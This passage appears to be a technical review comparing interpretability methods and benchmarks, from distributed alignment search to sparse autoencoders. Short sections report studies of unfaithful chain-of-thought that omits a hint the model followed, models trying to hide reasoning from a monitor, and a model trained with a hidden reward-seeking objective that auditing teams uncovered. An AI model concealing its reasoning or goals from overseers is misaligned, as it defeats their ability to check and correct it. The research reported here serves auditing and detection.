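A language model can replace a person in writing a description such as "questions about songs" for a unit that an autoencoder found. The explanation then belongs to more than one family. The table covers the methods that are hardest to classify.

| Method | Source of the units | Where people or labels enter | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distributed alignment search** | A direction fitted to a proposed algorithm | A person writes the algorithm | Swapping activations between inputs |
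| **Contrast-consistent search** | A direction fitted to pairs of opposite answers | A person designs the pairs | Accuracy on labelled statements |
| **Automatic labelling** | Neurons or dictionary units | A model names them, usually without human help | Predicting when the unit is active |
| **Attribution graphs** | Units of a transcoder | People group and name the units | Intervening on the groups |
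| **Decoding activations into words** | A vocabulary, or free text | Some versions train on questions with known answers | Questions with known answers |

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the part of a network that carries one variable of an algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, built it on the interchange intervention. If *h* is the activation vector for one input and *h*ₛ is the vector for another, swapping only the part along a direction *v* of length 1 gives

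*h*′ = *h* + [(*h*ₛ − *h*)·*v*] *v*

A person writes the algorithm, which predicts the output after each swap. DAS then keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts *v* by gradient descent so that the network's outputs match the predictions as often as possible. The share that match is the interchange intervention accuracy. If a variable needs several directions, DAS rotates the activation space and swaps several of the new axes. People have to find the number of axes by trial, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the number.

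For the small network, a reasonable algorithm is "find the stripes value and double it". Suppose *v* makes an angle θ with neuron *a*'s axis, and the two pictures differ by Δ*s* in stripes and Δ*g* in grass. The swap then changes the zebra score by

(1 + sin 2θ) Δ*s* + (cos 2θ) Δ*g*

The algorithm predicts a change of 2Δ*s*, which requires θ = 45°. DAS therefore recovers the direction (1, 1). The grass direction (1, −1) fails because swapping it never changes the score.

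DAS is a supervised method, because the researcher chooses the concept in advance and a proposed algorithm supplies a target for every training example. Méloux and colleagues also class it with the methods that propose an algorithm before searching the network. But each target is the output expected after an intervention, so DAS, unlike an ordinary probe, cannot succeed with a direction that has no effect on the network's output.

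Geiger and colleagues tested it on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. An algorithm that checks each pair separately reached 100 per cent accuracy in the first layer, while a search through groups of whole neurons reached only 60 per cent. An algorithm that copies the first object stayed near the chance level of 50 per cent. These figures come from the training data, so they may be somewhat too high.

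A second experiment shows that a perfect score can support the wrong description. The language model BERT had to decide whether one sentence follows from another after a word changes, as when "taxi" becomes "car". DAS found a perfect match for a variable recording whether the first word implies the second. But Geiger and colleagues could split this representation almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, which meant that BERT had stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

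### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can create the effect it seems to reveal. Their example is a network with three neurons that copies its input *x* to its output. The neurons have activations (*x*, 0, *x*) and output weights 0, 2 and 1. The first neuron varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, meaning it stays at 0 for every input. Only the third neuron transmits *x* to the output.

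Swapping activations along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally, from a run on 5 into a run on 1, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the third neuron had been swapped. The first neuron, which is disconnected from the output, supplied the difference between the inputs, and the swap turned it into activity in the dormant second neuron.

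Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. They searched for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, once in an MLP block that seemed to contribute little to the task and once in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on the output of the next set of weights. The second column below shows the percentage of the correct name's logit lead that each swap removed. A value above 100 per cent means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

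| Activations swapped | Lead removed, % | Answers flipped, % |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8 | 0.0 |
| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The direction in the residual stream keeps its effect, while the one in the MLP block loses most of it. Swapping the whole MLP block doesn't shift the model toward the wrong name at all.

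The developers of DAS disagreed. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows that the removal test also rejects directions that Makelov and colleagues accept. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron's axis is the obvious correct answer. But part of that axis lies in directions that the output weights ignore, and without that part, a swap from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8. Wu and colleagues also consider flipping 4.2 per cent of answers a failure to find anything, since their own studies often reach much higher accuracies. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the lead in logits, because several components may share a signal, so changing one of them may not flip the answer.

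The reply weakens the removal test but doesn't explain why a direction should matter when the block containing it does not. One possible explanation is that two real effects within the block cancel, as they do in the small network. If two pictures differ only in grass, swapping neuron *a* changes the zebra score by 1, and swapping both neurons changes nothing. Neuron *a*'s axis is an equal mix of the grass direction, which is disconnected from the score, and the direction (1, 1), along which the two pictures don't differ. Neuron *a* therefore fits the definition of a dormant pathway, even though grass does raise the score through *a* and *b* cancels the increase. Makelov and colleagues recognise the cancelling interpretation but find it implausible for real models, because nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

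### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS normally assumes that a network represents variables along straight lines in activation space. If some concepts have a more complicated form, researchers might want to replace the rotation DAS learns with a nonlinear map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on the map, almost any algorithm matches almost any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always give different activations and that some activation can produce each possible output. A flexible enough map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the two inputs used in an intervention and returns an activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts.

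The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data, but in experiments Sutter and colleagues learned maps that worked on held-out examples. Nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on the indirect-object task in language models with random weights, even though those models cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to 100 per cent only once the model had finished training. Geiger and colleagues had already found a milder version of the problem using linear maps. DAS did no better than chance on small random networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

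Linear maps can also produce misleading explanations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an added neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but connects to nothing later in the model. A map that combines this neuron with the direction controlling whether the next verb is singular or plural can make the model seem to choose the verb by gender ("the man is, the woman are"). They found such "parasite features" in trained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

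The small network shows why that extra flexibility matters. Two numbers are enough to describe its activations, the amount of grass *g* and the value of neuron *b*, because *a* = 2*g* + *b*. This is a valid linear map, but its axes are not perpendicular, so a rotation could not separate the two numbers this way. Swapping in grass while holding *b* fixed raises *a* by 2, so the zebra score also rises by 2. The swap works on every picture, with or without stripes, and suggests that grass matters as much as stripes.

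Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. The results also suggest two easy precautions. Researchers can run the same search on a random network, and they can check whether swapping the whole component has an effect consistent with the direction they found.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a probe for truth without labels that state what is true. It turns each question into two texts, one answered "yes" and one answered "no". The method subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "yes". If the probe gives the two texts probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋ of being true, training minimises

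[*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

This is an unsupervised method by the definition of the four families, although its result is a probe. It still relies on human judgement. People choose the pairs on the assumption that truth is what changes between "yes" and "no". They must also decide which end of the direction means "true", because a probe with every probability reversed has the same loss.

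The method's weakness is that properties other than truth can also minimize its loss. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe achieves zero loss by giving the "yes" text the value of that property and the "no" text the opposite value. A linear probe can't always do this, but the problem also arose in practice. When the researchers added either "banana" or "shed" to each text at random, the method often learned to tell the two words apart instead of true answers from false ones.

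The same ambiguity appears in the small network if each picture is paired with its opposite, so that a picture of stripes on bare ground is paired with one of grass without stripes. A perfect stripes probe and a perfect grass probe would each give 1 to one picture in every pair and 0 to the other, so both have zero loss and the objective favours neither. Labelled examples would distinguish the two probes, but the evidence that a probe found the intended concept would then be supervised. As with any probe, only an intervention could show that the network uses the concept.

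### Automatic labelling

In automatic labelling, a language model names the units, as a person does in manual inspection. The units usually come from the network itself or from a sparse autoencoder. In the example mentioned earlier, Bills and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. To score each label, they gave a model only the label, had it predict the neuron's activation on each token of other text, and measured the correlation with the real activations. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a label that scored 0.8 or more.

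Feldhus and Kopf note that a high score may reflect how well the predicting model spots patterns rather than how good the label is. The labels also change with the prompt and with the model that writes them. Other tests check whether inputs that match the label activate the unit more than inputs that don't, compare the label with a known concept, or use human ratings of the label. The most rigorous tests change the unit's activation and check whether the output shifts in the way expected from the label.

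A label can pass the other tests but fail this one. For example, "grass" would perfectly predict activity along the small network's direction (1, −1), but that activity has no effect on the zebra score.

Few researchers run causal tests on labels, so the general failure rate is unknown. Feldhus and Kopf's survey lists only three studies that tested labels by intervention, and it gives no overall failure rate. In the best-known individual result, Huang and colleagues (2023) examined the highest-scoring neuron labels for GPT-2 XL and found high error rates and little or no causal effect. Many of these neurons may be polysemantic, in which case no short label would have been right.

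Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, add a test to the labelling of neurons in image classifiers. Their method has three steps:

1. **Select.** It keeps neurons whose activation on their strongest images is far above their typical activation, and collects the top 20 images for each.
2. **Hypothesise.** It crops these images to the region that activated the neuron and groups similar crops. CLIP then picks the two best labels for each group from a fixed list.
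3. **Verify.** An image generator draws new pictures from each label. The label's activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 per cent of ordinary images do.

For one neuron, the first two steps produced two possible descriptions, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of small round beards activated the neuron 26 per cent of the time, and pictures of curly dense coats activated it 98 per cent of the time, so the test revealed a mistake that looking at the original images had not.

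On the classifier ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86.3 per cent, compared with 57.9 per cent for CLIP-Dissect. This comparison overstates the improvement in the labels, because the method discards labels with a below-average rate and then recalculates the average. Without this verification step the rate was 72.9 per cent, so roughly half of the advantage comes from removing bad labels. Removing them is useful, but leaves some neurons with fewer labels or none.

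The test intervenes on the input, so it shows what activates a neuron but not how the neuron affects the output. Ji and colleagues give one example of such an effect, in which switching off a neuron that responded to cats' eyes reduced accuracy mainly for categories of cats. The test also depends on the image generator. For a classifier of satellite photographs, the average rate was 75.5 per cent, partly because the generated images did not look much like real aerial views.

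### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is an attempt to explain one output of a language model as a network of named units. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Anthropic. They replace the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder and add error terms so that the modified model gives exactly the original output on the chosen prompt. They also fix the attention weights at their values for that prompt. Each unit's direct effect on every later unit is then its activation multiplied by a fixed number, and a program can calculate all these effects and discard the weak ones.

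The remaining circuit may still contain hundreds of units, so people read the examples that activate them, combine units with similar roles and name each group. The units therefore come from an unsupervised method, the connections from attribution and the final explanation from manual inspection. According to Feldhus and Kopf, describing whole circuits fully automatically is an open challenge.

In a companion study of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers used a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from a "Dallas" group through a "Texas" group to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" units with "California" units from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the "Texas" step affects the answer. But they reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the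 prompts they tried. Because the method fixes the attention weights, a graph also can't show why a head attended to one word and not another.

Faults in the dictionary also carry over to the graph. If the three-unit autoencoder described earlier supplied the units for the small network, a picture with both stripes and grass would activate only the merged unit. The graph would then contain a single connection, from "stripes on grass" to the zebra score, with a strength of 2, which would be arithmetically correct but misleading as an explanation.

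### Decoding activations into words

The logit lens is a simple way to turn an activation into words. It takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the step that normally converts the last layer's vector into a logit for each token. If "Rome" has the highest logit halfway through the model, that suggests the answer is already determined at that point. Its units of explanation are the tokens in the model's vocabulary, so the method needs no labels or training.

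The logit lens assumes that the middle layers represent information in the same form as the last layer. Where they don't, its output can be nonsense, so a variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues (2026) belongs to the same group. A Jacobian is the table of gradients of one set of quantities with respect to another, so it can describe how a small change would propagate through later layers.

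On the small network, the logit lens multiplies the activations by the output weights (1, 1) and gets the zebra score. It shows nothing about grass, which a probe would easily detect. The lens is therefore less likely than a probe to detect information that the network never uses, but in a deep model it may miss information that only later layers use.

Other methods, including LatentQA, activation oracles and a method by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026), train a language model to describe activations in free text. For LatentQA, researchers run a model on prompts whose content they know, save the activations, and train a copy of the model to answer questions about those activations. The correct answers, known from the prompts, serve as labels, so the method is partly supervised, but users can later ask about concepts that never appeared in training.

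A language model that describes another network's activations may give a fluent answer that is invented. Given activations for stripes on bare ground, it might output "a zebra on the savannah", adding the grass because zebras and grass often appear together in its training text. It might also compute something from the activations that the original network never computed, as a powerful probe can.

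Questions about facts that the prompt doesn't contain are a better test, because an activation oracle can't answer them correctly by reconstructing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained models to hold information that never appeared in the text they were reading, and found that activation oracles could recover some of it. A correct answer still doesn't show that the network was using the information at the time, so it is safest to treat the oracle's description as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the network.

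### A model's own written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people often read this text as an explanation. It fits none of the four families because the network itself outputs the explanation. Nobody applies a procedure to the network's activations, fits units to them or marks parts of the input. Feldhus and Kopf note that explanations written by language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful.

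A model reads its earlier reasoning text as it continues writing, so that text can be part of the computation that produces the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the model may also compute the answer in its activations and write steps that lead to it without having produced it.

In an Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning is faithful by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours one option. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had influenced the answer, so faithful reasoning should mention the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25 per cent of such cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

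Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A, and counted the pairs where a model systematically gave the same answer to both and justified each with a different argument. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost perfectly on this test but badly on the one with planted hints. The two tests measure different failures, since reasoning can be consistent and still omit a cause of the answer.

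A model's written reasoning is most likely to omit a cause of its answer when the model doesn't need to write that cause down. For example, a model can easily follow a hint without mentioning it, but has more trouble doing a long calculation without writing out the steps. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that when a task was hard enough to require written steps, models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read those steps. Researchers can check how much an answer depends on the written reasoning by altering a step and letting the model continue. If the answer changes accordingly, the model was using that step, although the reasoning may still omit other influences.

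## The families compared on the same tasks

Most of the studies described so far tested one family by a standard suited to it, such as deletion for attribution maps or reconstruction for dictionaries. Their scores can't show whether a probe does better than a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a heatmap. Since 2023, several groups have run methods from different families on the same task and judged them against a known answer or by a common score.

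### Locating a variable in a language model

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for locating a variable by their interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of activation swaps that produce the output expected under a given algorithm. One of the algorithms is column addition, which carries a 1 for 17 + 25 and a 0 for 30 + 47. Each method selects part of an activation vector as the place where the model stores the carried digit. If the choice is right, copying that part from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

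Distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method, learns its directions from the algorithm's predictions. The other methods start with units found without supervision (either the vector's own coordinates, its principal components or the units of a public SAE). They then use the algorithm's predictions to learn which units to swap, so they also benefit from supervision. The table shows averages over layers for three of the variables.

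| Part swapped | Position of the right answer, Gemma-2 2B | A city's continent, Gemma-2 2B | Carried digit, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 76 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected coordinates | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected principal components | 64 | 63 | 37 |
| Selected SAE units | 54 | 64 | 38 |
| Whole vector | 43 | 48 | 35 |

DAS does best, as expected, because it trains its directions to maximise this score. Mueller and colleagues treat its result as a target for unsupervised methods. The comparison between SAE units and coordinates is more informative, because the same procedure selected both. The SAE units are supposed to be meaningful, but they did no better than the coordinates, even though most of the coordinates come from the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. A set of arbitrary coordinates can evidently contain much of the information about a variable. The researchers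 did not tune every method exhaustively, so SAE units from a better dictionary might score higher.

Swapping the whole vector, the crudest method, sometimes does better than its average suggests. In Gemma-2's best layer, it transferred the answer to a science question every time, compared with 94 per cent for DAS. It can show where the answer is, but it can't separate the answer from other variables stored in the same place. It reached only 74 per cent for the position of the right answer in its best layer, while DAS reached 88.

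No method convincingly found the carried digit. All of them scored near chance on Gemma-2 and showed only faint signs of success on Llama-3.1. The models may not carry digits at all, or they may store the carried digit in a form that no set of linear directions captures. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements in locating variables among later entries to the benchmark that used nonlinear functions in training. These gains need a control before anyone treats them as discoveries, because Sutter and colleagues got nonlinear maps to fit even language models with random weights.

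### Finding the connections that matter

Mueller and colleagues also compared ways of finding circuits. They measured the gap between a circuit's performance and the full model's, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so a perfect score is 0. The table gives the results for the indirect-object task.

| How the method scores connections | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 |
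| By similarity between components' vectors, without intervention | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| By patching each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| By gradients averaged as in integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 |

On Qwen-2.5, gradients found far better circuits than patching did, even though they only estimate the effects that patching measures exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They used fewer examples for patching because it is so slow, and the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together. The second problem arises when components are redundant, as in the earlier network with two stripe detectors.

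They also trained a model to contain a known circuit and used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. The best gradient method scored 0.81 and the similarity method 0.71. Patching each connection scored 0.28, lower than the 0.44 for random scores. Intervening on each part therefore doesn't guarantee finding the right circuit, although the shortage of examples may again explain some of the failure.

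### Detecting a concept and producing it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods could detect a concept in text and make a model write about it (steering). It used two layers each of Gemma-2 2B and 9B and sampled 500 concepts for each layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the labels of SAE units. A language model wrote most of the example texts. Supervised methods received 144 training examples per concept. The test included near misses, which used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

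For steering, the researchers changed the model's activations while it answered an ordinary instruction. Another language model gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which falls sharply if any of them is low.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
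| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE unit chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE unit chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | Not tested |
| Gradient × input | 0.246 | Not tested |

Supervised methods were clearly better at detection than SAE units chosen by their labels. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 without using the language model's activations. A high detection score can therefore come from regularities in the text, so it is weak evidence about the network.

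The probe was almost the best detector but steered worse than the SAE units, so the choice of score matters a lot. The two scores probably differ because the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose a network has neurons *a* = *s* + *g* and *b* = *g*, where *s* is the amount of stripes in a picture and *g* the amount of grass. The combination *a* − *b* detects stripes perfectly, so a probe trained to detect stripes would use the direction (1, −1). But adding one unit of stripes changes the activations by (1, 0), while moving them by (1, −1) is equivalent to adding two units of stripes and removing one of grass. The difference of means estimates how activations change when the concept is present, which may be why it steered better than the probe.

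Steering doesn't measure faithfulness either. Prompting steered models best by a wide margin, but telling a model to mention a bridge doesn't explain its activations. In concept detection, the two gradient methods scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing, but they were used in an unusual way. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations and used the attribution scores for its output to detect the concept, so the result is weak evidence of how well heatmaps explain a network's own decisions.

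### A reply on behalf of sparse autoencoders

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bad labels partly explain the poor SAE results. An automatic system wrote the labels, and it often described individual words and missed more abstract concepts. If a unit labelled "baseball" responds to the word "base", a poor score on baseball reflects the label more than the unit.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced those labels with ones based on Stack Exchange posts, which users had tagged by topic. They matched a unit to a tag when the unit was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They discarded units that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches for each forum. Units chosen this way steered Gemma-2 9B almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, had in the original benchmark, but they still did worse than prompting.

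This is good evidence that some SAE units control the concepts they appear to represent, and that the original test underrated them. It doesn't show that a typical unit controls its concept, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts for which they had already found a promising unit, while the original benchmark drew its concepts from the list of labels. Their method also uses labelled posts to find the units, so the improvement came from adding supervision to an unsupervised dictionary.

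### SAE units against ordinary probes

If SAE units correspond to real concepts, a probe on a few of them should need less data and be more robust than one on the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2 9B. They used plentiful data and four harder conditions: few examples, classes of unequal size, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

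Picking the best of many SAEs by its test score would have been unfair, so for most of these conditions the researchers imitated someone who picks a method on validation data and then tests it once. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score when data were plentiful, and didn't meaningfully improve it when examples were few or classes were unequal. With wrong labels, SAE probes also showed no advantage in a direct comparison with logistic regression.

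SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes when the test data changed. One unit detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the unit wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The unit responded to something much narrower than its plausible label, "mentions of living rooms".

Kantamneni and colleagues also found that a weak baseline can make a method look better than it is. In one test, SAE probes could use each unit's highest activation anywhere in the text, while ordinary probes could use only the last token. The SAE probes outperformed the ordinary ones on 19.6 per cent of datasets, compared with 2.2 per cent when both were limited to the last token. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent.

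In a 2025 Google DeepMind report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a similar result on a practical task, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on this new material. A single SAE unit couldn't fit the training data well, and a probe with about 20 units fit it but did noticeably worse on the new prompts.

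To check whether the SAE itself was losing information, the team trained a linear probe on its reconstructions. This probe's AUROC was only about 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the real activations for familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower for new ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed about half of the gap between single units and ordinary probes. Partly because of these results, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

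Neither study shows that the ordinary probes were more faithful. A probe can detect harmful intent by combining many cues, whether or not the model uses that combination. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be accurate without a unit for it. Similarly, Kantamneni and colleagues say that even a dictionary of the model's true features might improve probes only slightly.

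### Looking for something nobody has named

All these tasks start with a named concept, which favours methods that can learn from labels. SAEs should have more of an advantage when researchers don't know what to look for. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE units that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, which then outperformed the SAE.

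Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. An SAE unit that separated the two responded mainly to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts did end with a full stop more often. But when the researchers ran the ordinary probe on millions of other tokens, punctuation again activated it most. The SAE therefore wasn't needed to find this problem, though SAEs may make such problems quicker to notice because their units come with descriptions.

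Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether explainability methods could be used to discover what triggers a network's errors. They trained an image classifier to respond wrongly to 12 triggers, called trojans, so they knew what the methods should find. Some triggers were small pasted patches, some were changes of visual style, and others were ordinary objects. For example, the network learned to label pictures containing a fork as cicadas.

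They gave 16 attribution methods pictures that already contained a patch and measured how closely each map matched the patch's position. Most methods did not clearly beat a simple edge detector. They tested nine feature visualisation and other synthesis methods by showing the resulting images to people, 100 for each method, and asking them to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, and participants averaged below 50 per cent with every method. None of the methods helped people find the style triggers. Visualising neurons inside the network worked less well than visualising the output neuron for the wrong category.

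The two tests are scored differently, so they don't show directly that synthesis beats attribution. But they do show that an attribution map can highlight a fork only if someone supplies a picture with a fork in it, while a synthesis method can start from the suspicious category alone. Participants in the synthesis test also chose from a list of possible triggers, which made the task easier. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

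Marks and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, set a comparable task with a language model. They trained the model to pursue a hidden objective of doing whatever the systems that score answers during training would rate highly, including things its developers didn't want. Four teams who didn't know about the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using SAEs, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

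Smith and colleagues consider this kind of exploration one of the more promising uses of SAEs. However, four teams with different members and different access are too few to show which method was responsible for the results. Searching the training data by meaning was also a good alternative to SAEs on this task. An investigator who has the training data may be able to find a planted trait by reading it, without explaining the network.

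### The argument for ranking the families

These results bear on a common argument about which families to trust:

1. A faithful explanation has to track what causes the network's output.
2. Only interventions reveal causes.
3. Researchers usually test circuits and learned features by intervention, but not probes or attribution maps.
4. Circuits and learned features are therefore more faithful.

The argument resembles the spectrum proposed by Barez and colleagues, but they rank the evidence and not the faithfulness of each family.

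The first premise is right for explanations of why a network gave an output, but it doesn't apply to claims about what information a layer contains, which a probe can establish. Causal power is also not enough to make something an explanation, because prompting had the strongest causal effect in the steering test, yet a prompt doesn't explain the model's mechanism.

Researchers can learn causes without intervening if they can see the whole mechanism, as they can in the small network. In large models, they need interventions to confirm a causal claim, but an intervention can mislead them about which parts belong in the explanation. Patching single connections ranked the parts of a known circuit worse than chance, and in Qwen-2.5 gradients found better circuits than patching did. Those circuits were still scored by intervening on whole sets of connections, so interventions were essential for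 checking the circuits, though not always the best way to find them.

The third premise describes circuits fairly well but the other methods badly. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that researchers had mostly evaluated SAEs by measures such as reconstruction, and Feldhus and Kopf's survey found that few studies have tested the labels of learned features by intervention. By contrast, DAS is a supervised method that relies on interventions throughout, Elazar and colleagues erased the directions their probes had found, and deletion tests for attribution maps intervene on the input.

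Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because an explanation can fail its test. When Mueller and colleagues tested SAE units by intervention, the units did no better than arbitrary coordinates. An untested attribution map may also be correct, since testing an explanation changes how much reason people have to believe it, not whether it is true.

### Whether the check matters more than the family

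A rival view is that the check applied to an explanation matters more than the family that produced it. The steering benchmark supports this view with two results that could not have been predicted from the family alone. Linear probes ranked near the top on detection and near the bottom on steering. Changing how researchers chose a unit from the same SAE raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 without improving its steering.

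The methods differ more than the rival view suggests, although that view is right about how to assess a finished explanation. When Mueller and colleagues applied one check to all their methods, DAS still had the highest average score for nearly every variable. This is probably because DAS uses interventions in training, whereas an ordinary probe uses only labels and an SAE uses reconstruction. The division into four families doesn't capture this difference in what the methods optimise, since DAS and ordinary probes are both supervised. The check is also less independent for DAS, which is trained on the same kind of score later used to evaluate it.

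Checks also can't generate new explanations, and each family limits which ones researchers can find. Probes cover only the concepts on a list, attribution maps only the inputs someone has collected, and SAEs only the units their training happens to find. Researchers could have run every available check on attribution maps of ordinary photographs without suspecting that a fork would make the classifier predict "cicada".
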